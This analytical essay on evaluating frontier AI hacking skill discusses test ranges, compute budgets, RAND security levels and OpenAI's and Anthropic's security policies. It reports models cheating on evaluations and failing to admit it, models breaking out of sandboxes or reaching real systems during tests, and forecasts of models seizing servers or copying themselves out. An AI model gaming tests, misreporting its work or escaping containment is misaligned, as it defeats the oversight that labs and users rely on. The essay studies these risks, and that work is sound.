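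The network had automatic security software, but no staff watched for intrusions and no person or AI system responded to alarms. The median run took more than 15 hours, which would give a competent security team some time to notice unusual activity. In the fastest run, the team would have had about five hours.

Other simplifications may have made the range harder to attack. It had no real users for an attacker to deceive and none of the forgotten old machines that accumulate in large organisations. It also ran entirely on the company's own computers, whereas most organisations now rely on cloud services for logins and security. AISI calls such a network unusual today, and it is unclear whether cloud services would have helped the models or the defenders.

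A model can take over a carefully built network without being able to defeat the best-protected products in it. In Zero Energy, GPT-6 Astra compromised a hardened network every time, while in FrontierCyber, Irregular found that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". These results are compatible because the tests set different problems. FrontierCyber gives the model a particular product and an objective, and the model fails if it can't defeat that product. A network offers many products, settings and accounts, and the model needs only one combination that works. In Zero Energy, it also had the unintended access.

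### Limits on computing

Testers have to stop a run at some point, and if they stop too early, the model looks less skilled than it is. This matters more with each generation of models. Older models often got stuck or lost track of their work, so a larger budget mostly added expense without improving their results. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, AISI and Irregular found that models released since November 2025 could productively use budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual.

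AISI gave the models up to 50 million tokens per attempt and let them summarise earlier work so that they could continue beyond their normal memory limit. The models solved about 8% of the puzzles only after using between 10 and 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, which works out at between five and six points per doubling.

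A test with a small budget could therefore put a model below a danger threshold that it would cross with a larger budget. The larger budget need not be expensive. At 50 million tokens, the average run cost around $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60. The cost of a full evaluation comes from repeating many tasks many times, which an attacker with a single target does not have to do.

Irregular proposes measuring the cost per success, which is the total cost of all runs divided by the number that succeed. If a run costs $10 and one in five succeeds, a success costs $50. On hard tasks this figure tends to be high at small budgets, where almost every run fails. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again as the extra money goes to runs that have already made a fatal mistake. A budget near the lowest point gives a tester a good estimate of the model's skill without overspending, and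 gives an attacker the best value. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run on Zero Energy, so a success there costs about as much as a run.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, examined whether AISI's larger budgets were large enough. They compared each model's score at the budget limit with its score at half that limit, and counted the model as still improving if the difference implied a gain of at least one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. On 71 of AISI's puzzles, all ten models studied were still improving at 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, three of five were still improving at 100 million. The other two had levelled off, probably because Claude Sonnet 4.5 was stuck near the beginning and the newer version of Mythos Preview was already completing most of the steps.

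A token limit hurts performance most on longer tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from July 2026, found that the number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would need. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour's work takes millions and a week's work takes billions. No model finished The Last Ones with a limit below 30 million tokens. When AISI raised the limit on its puzzles from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the longest task the best models could reliably complete rose from about 2 expert hours to 14.

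The same effect appears on Zero Energy, where GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens. If AISI had applied the 50-million-token limit from its puzzle tests, at least half of the model's successful runs would have counted as failures.

A low score is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a skill unless the testers show that more compute would not have helped. Even a score achieved with a large compute budget is a lower bound, because testers generally use simple scaffolds and let the model work without help. AISI did not measure what GPT-6.2 Astra could do with an expert guiding it, and an expert could presumably stop it from wasting hours on a hopeless approach.

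### Cheating

Cheating can make a model look more skilled than it is. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, also from July 2026, defines cheating as taking a shortcut to the goal that falls outside the task's scope or breaks its rules, whether or not the model intends to deceive. In a capture-the-flag puzzle, the model might look up a published solution, attack a system that is not the target, or try to extract the answer from the testing software. If it then submits the correct flag, the automatic scorer records a success.

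AISI used another model to review full records of the test runs, including the tested model's reasoning and actions. Every model in the study sometimes tried to cheat, though none was prompted to. The Decoder reports that, over 475 runs per model, the rate ranged from 7.8% for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, with GPT-5.6 Sol at 12.6%. These are minimum figures, because the reviewing model may have missed some attempts. AISI found no clear relation between a model's skill and how often it cheats, and suspects that a lab's training methods matter more.

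AISI could not reliably detect cheating just by questioning the models or reading their written reasoning. When questioned afterwards, the models did not reliably admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules. They often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning, and in other cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and went ahead anyway.

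Cheating probably does not inflate the published scores much. AISI reads the transcripts by hand before it publishes a capability result, and as far as it knows, no model has cheated successfully in the results it reports. This check depends on reviewers recognising shortcuts, and a more skilled model may find ones that are harder to recognise. Manual review also takes time, which testers may not have if a lab wants to release a model quickly. According to AISI, cheating significantly affected the evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do.

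Removing these runs from a score leaves out some of the offensive skill that a lab has to contain. A model that attacks the testing software has broken the rules, but it has also chosen a target for itself and tried to break in. In March 2026 AISI introduced a separate benchmark, SandboxEscapeBench, to measure safely whether agents can break out of a sandbox.

### Missing defenders

In most of these tests, no one is trying to stop the model. It can generate any amount of suspicious activity, repeat an action a thousand times, or crash a service and try again. Against an organisation with good monitoring, any of these could end the attack, so success rates from undefended targets are probably too high. The size of the error is unknown because AISI and Irregular have not published results for the same network with and without active defenders.

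A result from Irregular suggests that leaving defenders out of a test could make a large difference. The company's Atomic Challenges test separate skills in small tasks. GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% in attacking simulated networks, up from 94% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100% in finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85%. In evasion, or avoiding detection, it scored 52%, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A test without defenders would measure the newer model's gains in breaking in but would not show that it had barely improved at avoiding detection.

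Adding defenders would make the tests more realistic but their results harder to interpret, because the score would also depend on how good the defenders were. A lab would still learn more from such a test than from another undefended network, because it could use its own monitoring staff and alarms. AISI said in April 2026 that it planned ranges with active monitoring and real-time responses to incidents. Zero Energy's automatic security software is a partial step toward this.

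### Worn-out tests

A test stops being informative once the best models pass nearly all of it. Every leading model has solved AISI's basic puzzles since at least February 2026, and GPT-5.5 scored 99% at the second-highest level. AISI reported in May that Mythos Preview completed the six longest puzzles in its suite every time, even when limited to 2.5 million tokens. Each would take an expert at least eight hours. Without the token limit, models succeeded so often that AISI could no longer calculate how long a task they could handle.

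AISI kept the token limit for that calculation partly for this reason, accepting that it understates the models' skill so that scores can be compared over time. A comparison between this year's models and last year's can therefore be sound even when both scores are too low. But newer models gain more from extra tokens, so the limit also hides part of the improvement.

Building a harder test doesn't solve the problem for long. AISI needed a new range because The Last Ones could no longer separate the strongest models, but GPT-6.2 Astra solved the new one, Zero Energy, in the first round of testing, on 10 to 13 November 2026. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer", as Constantin reports. The model succeeded in all twelve runs, which sets a lower bound on its skill on networks of this kind, but the testers will need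 a harder range to find its limit.

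## Putting security and skill on one scale

The gap consists of the attackers that available models make possible and that a lab can't stop. Suppose a lab's defences would stop ten experienced criminals working for several months, but not a hundred specialists working for a year. If a model lets three people do the work of ten, the lab can still stop them. If it lets ten people do the work of a hundred, those ten can get in and are part of the gap.

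The gap does not include an intelligence agency that could already have stolen from the lab in 2024, because AI models did not create that threat, though the lab still has to worry about it. A lab can therefore have weak security and a small gap if models have done little to help the attackers it already feared.

Which models count as available depends on the threat. An outside attacker can use any model that can be run without its developer's permission. If the threat is a lab's own model acting from inside, the model that counts is the newest one on the lab's servers, released or not. A lab's security can therefore fall behind the inside threat months before it falls behind the outside one.

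The argument for measuring the gap has four steps:

1. A lab at a given security level stops attackers up to the matching operational capacity.
2. Test results show how much operational capacity a model supplies.
3. Attackers can obtain that skill without effective safeguards.
4. So one can subtract the lab's level from the attackers' class.

For example, if a lab is at SL3 and a model raises ordinary professionals from OC2 to OC4, the lab is one level short. Every step of this calculation needs some correction before the result is meaningful.

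### What a security level promises

The first step is true by definition, since RAND calls a system SL3 if it would probably stop attackers up to OC3. It is harder to find out whether a real lab has reached a given level. A clean record is only weak evidence that it has, while a single break-in by a lone professional is strong evidence against a claim to SL2. Outsiders can therefore be more confident that a lab is below a level than that it has reached one.

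A lab also has separate security levels for its weights and its know-how. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found 44 ways of stealing research know-how, and their framework describes the security a lab would probably need to protect a particular insight against a particular class of attacker. Dean assumes that a thief has to move around two terabytes a month to steal a model's weights, but only one kilobyte to steal important research secrets, so a limit on outgoing data would hinder only the theft of weights.

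The first step is valid if it names the asset. Someone could try to refute the claim that a lab has "SL3 for the weights", but calling it "an SL3 lab" combines claims about several assets.

### What a model adds to an attacker

Operational capacity consists of people, time, money, infrastructure and access, and a model supplies only some of these. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), judges it highly likely that AI will make hostile actors faster, more efficient and able to work at a larger scale, but unlikely that it will fundamentally change their goals. That help could still matter a great deal because, as an analysis in Just Security points out, the number of skilled operators often limits today's operations.

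The most direct way to measure the help is to give some people a model and compare them with people who have none. AISI commissioned RAND to do this. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 157 participants, run from September 2025 to January 2026. Only half could use AI tools. The participants ranged from novices to people with technical backgrounds, and they attempted three attack chains, each a series of steps from the start of an attack to its goal. The models included OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

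On the easiest chain, access to AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, while technical participants were 1.4 times faster.

Most of these differences were not statistically significant, and the trial was small for detecting them. If half the participants were novices, each group would have had about 39 of them, and on a task that half of people complete, chance alone could easily produce a difference of up to 22 percentage points. The completion times are even harder to interpret because they cover only people who finished. If AI helped some slow novices finish when they would otherwise have given up, the trial understates how much time AI saved.

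Novices gained most on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues think AI helped more by giving them basic skills and the motivation to continue than by boosting them steadily throughout. Half of those with AI met refusals from safeguards, and 40% of that group needed three or more follow-ups. An attacker with an unrestricted model would not have lost time to these refusals.

Other evidence points the opposite way on who benefits. Hack The Box, a cybersecurity training company, compared 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 human-only teams in a three-day competition. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports that experienced teams gained a lot and weaker teams did less well. The teams may have differed in more than their use of AI, so the result is weaker evidence than a randomised trial of the same size. But if a model's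 effect depends on who uses it, that effect can't be represented as a fixed amount of operational capacity added to every attacker.

RAND's results were also soon out of date. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, June 2026) reports giving the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. It solved every one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and the human mainly dealt with processes that had hung. People in RAND's trial had eight hours and a chatbot, and almost never solved the harder challenges.

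The two results are consistent if the human user was the bottleneck in 2025. A chatbot's user had to understand its advice and carry it out, while an agent does the work itself. This supports the second step of the argument, because tests of a model working alone are now better evidence of what a novice could do with it. The support is only partial because the targets were still passive, and Sperisen and colleagues want future tests to include defenders who can detect an attack and respond. They also saw one model use progress that a different model had left behind on a target, which saved it time and money, so results from a reused target can overstate a model's skill.

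The tests support the claim that a current agent can supply hours of skilled technical work that an amateur would once have had to hire someone to do. That work is only one part of operational capacity, and the agent can't supply the rest of what distinguishes RAND's higher capacity classes.

### Mythos and the classified systems

Mark Warner, vice-chair of the US Senate Intelligence Committee, told a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 11 June 2026 that Anthropic's Mythos had broken into "almost all of our classified systems" in hours, not weeks. He attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the National Security Agency (NSA) and US Cyber Command. It seemed to show a model defeating some of the best-protected networks in the world.

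An unnamed US official later gave a more modest account in an Associated Press story, which SecurityWeek ran as *Anthropic's Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says*. The official said that Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had tested the systems together, and that Mythos had identified certain flaws within hours. The official added that this did not mean Mythos could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

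The difference matters because finding a flaw is only the start of a break-in. Shashank Joshi, who had quoted Warner in *The Economist*, also warned against taking the quote literally. Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn't hacked by AI* reports that Joshi thought the result must have depended on using Mythos with other tools "under very particular conditions". The test was an internal exercise, not an intrusion from outside.

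So the public record consists of a senator's summary of a conversation and one anonymous official's correction of it. Neither includes the number of systems, the access the testers started with, or how long the same team would have needed without the model. Even if Warner was exactly right, the result would be hard to place on RAND's scale. The NSA, which is about as capable as any attacker, reportedly ran the test on its own networks. Its success would show what Mythos adds to a leading state agency that knows the target, but an amateur with the same model might fail. The episode is reasonable evidence that Mythos can find flaws in carefully protected systems, but it doesn't do much to establish how much operational capacity the model supplies.

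### Getting the skill without the safeguards

The most impressive test results come from versions of models that outsiders cannot obtain. AISI notes in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that it had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not describe the versions on public sale. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) likewise explains for general readers that the test does not show that a customer could use the public model to break into a real company.

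For an ordinary outsider, the third step is false on the day a lab finishes testing its best model. The reply is that it becomes true later. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates the delay by comparing two open-weight models with older closed ones. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. On the longer cyber ranges, it matched only Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI puts the delay at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025.

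Safeguards barely hindered these tests. At advertised prices, a 100-million-token attempt on a range cost roughly $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro was not the best value for every purpose, because it did not get as far through The Last Ones as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a leading model for cyber work.

OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November 2026. If the lag holds, an open-weight model will have similar skill between mid-March and mid-June 2027. AISI cautions that its comparison does not show whether open-weight developers can repeat the large jumps that began with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026, so the lag could lengthen again. The lag also describes only models that anyone can download. It does not apply to a thief who has a copy of the weights, or to the model itself when it acts inside the lab.

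The record of actual attacks raises a different doubt. If models were turning amateurs into skilled attackers, we would expect many more break-ins. Martin (2026) wrote in September, in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in cyberattacks. This is a good reason not to equate skill with harm. It is weaker evidence about the gap, which concerns the attackers that models make possible, whether or not they have chosen a target. A general count of attacks also would not reveal one careful attempt on a frontier lab.

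### Why the levels do not subtract

RAND's levels are a ranking, with no fixed distance between levels. Subtracting them can therefore show that a lab is behind, but not by how much.

Better models can raise an attacker's class, if the classes are fixed at 2024 abilities, or lower the lab's level, if the classes are updated as attackers' abilities improve. Making both changes counts the same model twice. Fixing the classes is simpler, because the lab's level then changes only when the lab changes its defences.

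Security and skill can still be compared without arithmetic. RAND scored how feasible 38 methods of theft were for each class of attacker. Experts could score the methods again for attackers who have a given model, then check whether the lab's defences would stop each one. The gap would be a list of methods that a class of attacker can now use and the lab cannot stop.

A professional working alone who could not have found a new flaw in a well-tested program in 2024 might be able to with a strong enough model. The lab then has a gap for this method unless it has a second barrier behind the program. The model does not make the same person better at entering a guarded building, so the score for that method stays the same. Scoring each method separately is less informative about overall security than a single number would be, but it identifies a specific gap for the lab to fix.

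The method still depends on expert judgement, and RAND's experts disagreed most about the strongest attackers. But the method would at least show where experts disagree. Two people arguing over whether a lab's security is one level short or two may have different methods of theft in mind.

### What $10 million buys

RAND gives an OC4 operation, which is standard work for a leading state agency, a budget of up to $10 million. Constantin reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168, so the full budget would pay for about 60,000 runs. At GPT-6 Astra's median of $429, it would pay for about 23,000. These estimates treat the median cost as the average, so a few very expensive runs would lower them.

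| Attacker class | Maximum budget | Zero Energy runs at $168 each |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | $1,000 | 5 |
| OC2 | $10,000 | 59 |
| OC3 | $1 million | about 6,000 |
| OC4 | $10 million | about 60,000 |
| OC5 | $1 billion | about 6 million |

An amateur's budget covers five runs, and GPT-6.2 Astra never needed more than one. The price of computing therefore does little to keep attackers in the lower OC classes from doing this kind of work. The model also costs less than staff. An OC4 operation that spent its whole budget on 100 people working 2,000 hours each would pay $50 per hour of work, while GPT-6.2 Astra cost about $11 an hour over its median run of 15.4 hours.

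Low prices also help defenders, but defenders have more to cover. *Tipping the Scales* (2025) warns that defenders may become unable to afford the best AI for everything they have to protect, while attackers can still afford to use it against one part.

None of this gives the chance of breaking into a lab. Runs against the same network are not independent, because they all depend on whether it contains a route the model can find. If it contains none, all 60,000 runs fail. So if there is a 50% chance that it contains one, the attacker's overall chance of success cannot exceed 50%, no matter how many runs the money buys.

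On a monitored network, a failed run can also alert the defenders and spoil the next one. The $168 is the cost of a success with no security team watching and an advantage from a setup error. Nobody has published a cost for an actively defended network.

The calculation is even less relevant to bribery or physical access. An agency needs someone who can approach an engineer, judge whether a bribe will be welcome and keep the arrangement secret, and it needs a person in the building to take a disk from a data centre. Running the model more times would not provide either. The table would therefore show the same result for two labs with identical networks, even if one vetted its staff and guarded its doors far better.

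### An early attempt to chart both

Dean compared security and skill in the April 2025 security forecast for *AI 2027*, a scenario of how AI might develop up to the end of 2027. The forecast follows a fictional leading US lab. It rates the security of the lab's model weights on RAND's scale, using decimals for progress between levels. It measures the skill of the lab's best internal model by a "hacking horizon", the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time at no greater cost than human experts. Task length is the time a top team of five would need.

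| Date | Forecast security level for weights | Forecast hacking horizon |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 2.2 | 10 minutes |
| December 2025 | 2.7 | 50 minutes |
| December 2026 | 3.3 | 5 hours |
| April 2027 | 3.8 | 24 hours |
| August 2027 | 4.3 | 400 hours |
| December 2027 | 5 | 200,000 hours |

Over the first two years of the forecast, security rises by about one level while the hacking horizon grows thirtyfold. These figures alone do not show a widening gap, because the two columns have different units and the forecast does not calculate a difference between them.

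Dean collected estimates from ten participants in a January 2025 security workshop of how skilled a model would have to be to take control of its own server in an SL4 data centre. They put the required horizon at about 270 days, and at about 300 days for a model to copy itself out of the data centre. Dean treated both as roughly a year of work and expected the leading lab's model to reach that level around October 2027. Ten people's guesses are weak evidence for a conversion between security and skill, but the question was the right one because it linked a level of defence to a level of skill through a particular act.

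In May 2026, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. AISI estimates that the range would take one expert 20 hours, which would be four hours for a team of five if they could divide the work perfectly. On that assumption, the model came close to Dean's skill forecast for December 2026 about seven months early.

Dean, however, discounts results from exercises designed to be solvable, because he thinks a team on a real job might have to try about five approaches before one worked. Dividing four hours by five gives 48 minutes, almost exactly his figure for December 2025. By that measure, the model would have arrived five months late.

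GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve successes on Zero Energy in November 2026 should be discounted less, because nobody had planted a route through that network. A top team would probably have needed more than five hours on a network that took five months to build and secure. If so, skill has reached Dean's December 2026 figure on time or early, though the accidental head start makes that conclusion less certain.

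The forecast for security is much harder to check. Dean expected US labs to move towards level 3 in 2026, mainly by restricting the fast connections out of their data centres. Anthropic has since described restrictions of this kind, so the forecast was right about the type of work for at least one lab. But no observable event distinguishes a lab at 2.7 from one at 3.3. Even the starting figure was an estimate, based partly on the assumption that around 1,000 employees at a leading lab could work with the weights.

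Dean also charted the chance that a model would take over some of its lab's computers so firmly that people could regain control only by shutting them down, which he put at 1% for December 2026. During security tests that summer, models built by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google got into real systems. Martin reports that most of them got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials. Dean's forecast doesn't cover models that stray into someone else's system during a test, and a model that finds a working password needs very little of the skill that a hacking horizon measures.

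## What security the labs' own policies require

Dean forecast how much security a given level of hacking skill would call for. Frontier labs make a similar judgement in their own policies by setting capability thresholds, which are levels of model skill that call for stronger protection. A lab describes in advance what a dangerous model could do, tests each new model against that description, and adds protection once a model matches it or comes too close for the lab to rule out a match. This lets the lab put off the most expensive security until a model needs it.

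Labs need security in place earlier than most other safeguards. A filter against harmful requests only has to work once customers get the model, but a thief can copy the weights during training, and a model can break out of its sandbox during its first test. A policy that requires stronger security only at release is too late to prevent either. The policy also has to specify which attackers the security should stop, because a long list of controls may still not stop the most likely attackers.

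### OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers risks of severe harm, meaning harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or that costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. It has two thresholds for cyber skill. A model reaches the High threshold if it removes the bottlenecks that limit today's attacks, either by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real operations.

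OpenAI classes a model as Critical if, given tools, it can find zero-days of every severity in many hardened, critical systems and build working exploits for them without human help. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. OpenAI reasons that a High model makes existing dangers much worse, while a Critical model creates unprecedented ones.

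OpenAI warns that a model rated High that can also work alone for long periods might get past sandboxes and monitoring, and that OpenAI could then lose its ability to track all other risks. At the Critical level, it lists its own infrastructure alongside military and industrial systems as targets an attacker could hack.

A High model must have safeguards against misuse before outside release and safeguards against misaligned behaviour before large-scale internal use. Security controls must be in place earlier, during development, to protect the weights. These controls include layered defences, strict limits on access, approval by more than one person for changes to critical infrastructure, checks on suppliers, staff on call at all hours, penetration tests, and regular outside audits.

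These are sensible measures, and several also appear in RAND's benchmarks for SL2 and SL3. But OpenAI describes the attackers only as "external and internal adversaries", which could mean anyone from a single employee to a foreign intelligence agency. An online critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, argues that nobody can evaluate a security level from principles like these, and that the framework lacks ways to hold the company to account. The same controls also apply to models that reach the High threshold for biological weapons or for speeding up AI research, so the framework requires no security measures specific to a model's hacking skill.

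According to the critique, a model could also give human attackers so much help before it automates anything that it does great harm while still below High. OpenAI has reduced this problem by acting early. *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* describes OpenAI's planning as though each new model could reach High, and in February 2026 the company released the first model it treated as High for cyber.

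The 2025 framework lists no controls for Critical models. Instead, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. At the time, OpenAI had no such model and expected to update the framework before it had one. The rule is strong in that it covers development as well as release. But it lets OpenAI put off the hardest part, deciding how much security is enough, until it may already have a model it wants to finish and sell.

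OpenAI's leadership makes that decision on the recommendation of an internal Safety Advisory Group, but it can also decide without the group, and the board can reverse the decision. OpenAI may also relax its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer.

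### Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI had to apply the Critical rule in the summer of 2026. In July, one of its unreleased models breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. OpenAI then paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks to strengthen its research systems. The pause affected part of the training of Astra, another unreleased model, which was not involved in the breach.

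On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, a conclusion it had reached the night before, after a few days of tests. It introduced stricter controls, including isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, and stronger protection and encryption of the weights. It also paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet these controls.

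On 18 August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a significant number of Astra and cyber-related research workloads were still on hold, and that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI was also holding back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. It now monitored Astra whenever the model was used with tools. Staff were expected to pause the activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alarm was false.

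OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August. Four days later, it designated Astra its first Critical model in *Path to Astra* (2026), partly because Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. In the same announcement, OpenAI judged its safeguards sufficient for release. The model went on sale as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning.

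OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release, lists four internal protections for Astra and similar models:

- stricter isolation
- encryption of checkpoints, the copies of the weights that a lab saves during training
- monitoring of everything the model does, including its written reasoning
- an alignment test that a model must pass before staff can use it

The threshold clearly affected what OpenAI did. The company acted on a suspicion before it had a firm finding, and it accepted delays to its most valuable work. It is less clear whether OpenAI followed the framework's wording, because it never stopped all development of Astra. Smaller-scale work continued under the stricter controls. One could argue that the 7 August announcement specified the new controls, so only work that fell short of them had to stop. One could also argue that a few lines in an announcement are not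 a standard, and that all development should have stopped until OpenAI had written one. The framework does not define how detailed the standard must be, so either reading is possible.

OpenAI has also said little publicly about protecting Astra from theft. In the September designation, it planned for two dangers, misuse by malicious people and unauthorised actions by Astra itself. Against malicious users, it relies on trained refusals, filters, and closer monitoring of risky accounts, none of which would stop a thief who had a copy of the weights. Encrypted checkpoints do help against theft, because a thief would need the key as well as the file. But OpenAI has not specified which attackers it expects to keep from getting both. It could name a class of attacker without revealing the details of its defences, which it has good reason to keep secret.

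OpenAI's practice has continued to change faster than its written policy. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that labs should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI was still working on a framework to make this a rule. At the time, its most capable models were in a second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access.

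EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) describes OpenAI's rules as of November. Models and their safeguards must pass a safety review before they move from research to use by employees, and another before public release. OpenAI can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, and the output also stops if the control system fails. The company held back GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its standards. These rules are more specific than the 2025 framework, but they mainly concern containment, which means keeping a model's actions inside the systems it is allowed to use.

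### The attackers that ASL-3 left out

Anthropic used to tie security to its models' skill through numbered AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, each a set of safeguards and security controls. The ASL-3 security standard was meant to stop criminal groups, corporate spies and ordinary employees, but not state programmes that targeted Anthropic specifically with new methods of attack. Anthropic treated offensive cyber capability as an area to investigate and set no formal threshold for it.

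Version 2.2 of the policy took effect on 14 May 2025, the month Anthropic first applied ASL-3, and further narrowed the range of attackers it covers. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the earlier text had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders. Under RAND's SL3, by contrast, a lab should be able to stop insiders.

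Anthropic based the change on the dangers that ASL-3 was meant to address. In its main scenario for biological and chemical weapons, many people cause harm using an unguarded model. Anthropic thought this was more likely to result from a trick that defeats the safeguards for everyone than from theft of the weights, and it judged that the few employees able to steal them added little to the risk. For automated AI research, its main concern was that a model could sabotage work inside the company, which does not require theft.

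This reasoning is plausible for those dangers but does not apply well to hacking. One thief with a skilled hacking model could do great harm, so even a single employee able to copy the weights would be a serious risk. Because the policy had no cyber threshold, it did not require Anthropic to reconsider the exclusion as its models became better at hacking.

### Anthropic's current policy

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 as version 3.0, and version 3.4 has been in force since 8 July. The policy now separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks every frontier developer should do.

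| Capability | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep ASL-3 protections or better | Precautions against opportunistic theft of weights |
| Replacing the rare experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons | Extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses | Security roughly at SL4 |
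| Sabotage by a misaligned model with broad access to sensitive systems | Report on the models' behaviour, monitoring and overall risk | A strong argument that models will not commit sabotage that makes a global catastrophe much more likely |
| Automating or dramatically accelerating AI research | Ambitious security research, and AI analysis of logs from all critical development work | Security roughly at SL4, and protection against insiders up to the chief executive |

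The table does not include offensive cyber capability, so a model could go from finding simple flaws to taking over hardened networks without crossing any threshold in the policy. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critique of version 3.0, thezvi notes that cyber remained a core test for OpenAI and Google, and wonders whether Anthropic dropped it because its models would pass every test.

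Hacking skill still matters indirectly to Anthropic's policy. For automated research, the policy recommends that developers defend against the strongest plausible attackers, except those bound by a credible safety regime. If better models make attackers stronger, developers will need stronger security to meet this recommendation. Hacking skill would also make it easier for a misaligned model to commit sabotage. But both effects depend on a threshold that Anthropic does not define by hacking skill.

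The SL4 recommendation may also fall short of Anthropic's own goal. For models that could automate AI research, Anthropic wants assurance that stolen weights would not help even users backed by top-tier states to cause catastrophic harm. RAND's SL4 should stop most standard operations by those states, but only SL5 addresses their top priorities. A model that could automate AI research might well be one of those priorities. Anthropic does describe SL4 as approximate, and the strength of the attackers could raise the requirement.

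The recommended security level has not changed since Anthropic published version 3.0 of its policy, but the conditions that trigger it have. Version 3.0 set the research threshold at a model that could compress two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Version 3.4 sets it at models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or at a doubling of the rate of AI progress that plausibly comes from automated research. Anthropic acknowledges in the change log that this threshold has been hard to define. If a company cannot say exactly when a threshold has been crossed, outsiders will find it hard to show that stronger security is overdue.

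### Why Anthropic won't commit to SL4 alone

Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. The company now thinks that keeping this commitment could make the world less safe. If one careful lab paused to build better protections while others carried on, the least careful labs would set the pace of development, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but considered it likely enough to prepare for. It therefore says it "cannot commit" to following its recommendations for the industry on its own.

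Anthropic did make narrower commitments that depend on competitors. If it has a model that crosses the research threshold and clear evidence that nobody else will have one soon, it will delay development as needed to make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level can make such a case, it will match their overall protection and delay development until it has done so. If one competitor adopts a better protection that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to copy it but will not necessarily delay development.

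thezvi replies that these commitments miss the most likely case, in which Anthropic has a strong competitor with worse protections and no significant lead. The critique also objects that no rule stops Anthropic from releasing a model, and that Anthropic decides whether its own safety argument is strong. On this view, the old levels were useful because they tied the company's hands. It had to do what it had promised, even if that became expensive, or admit that it hadn't.

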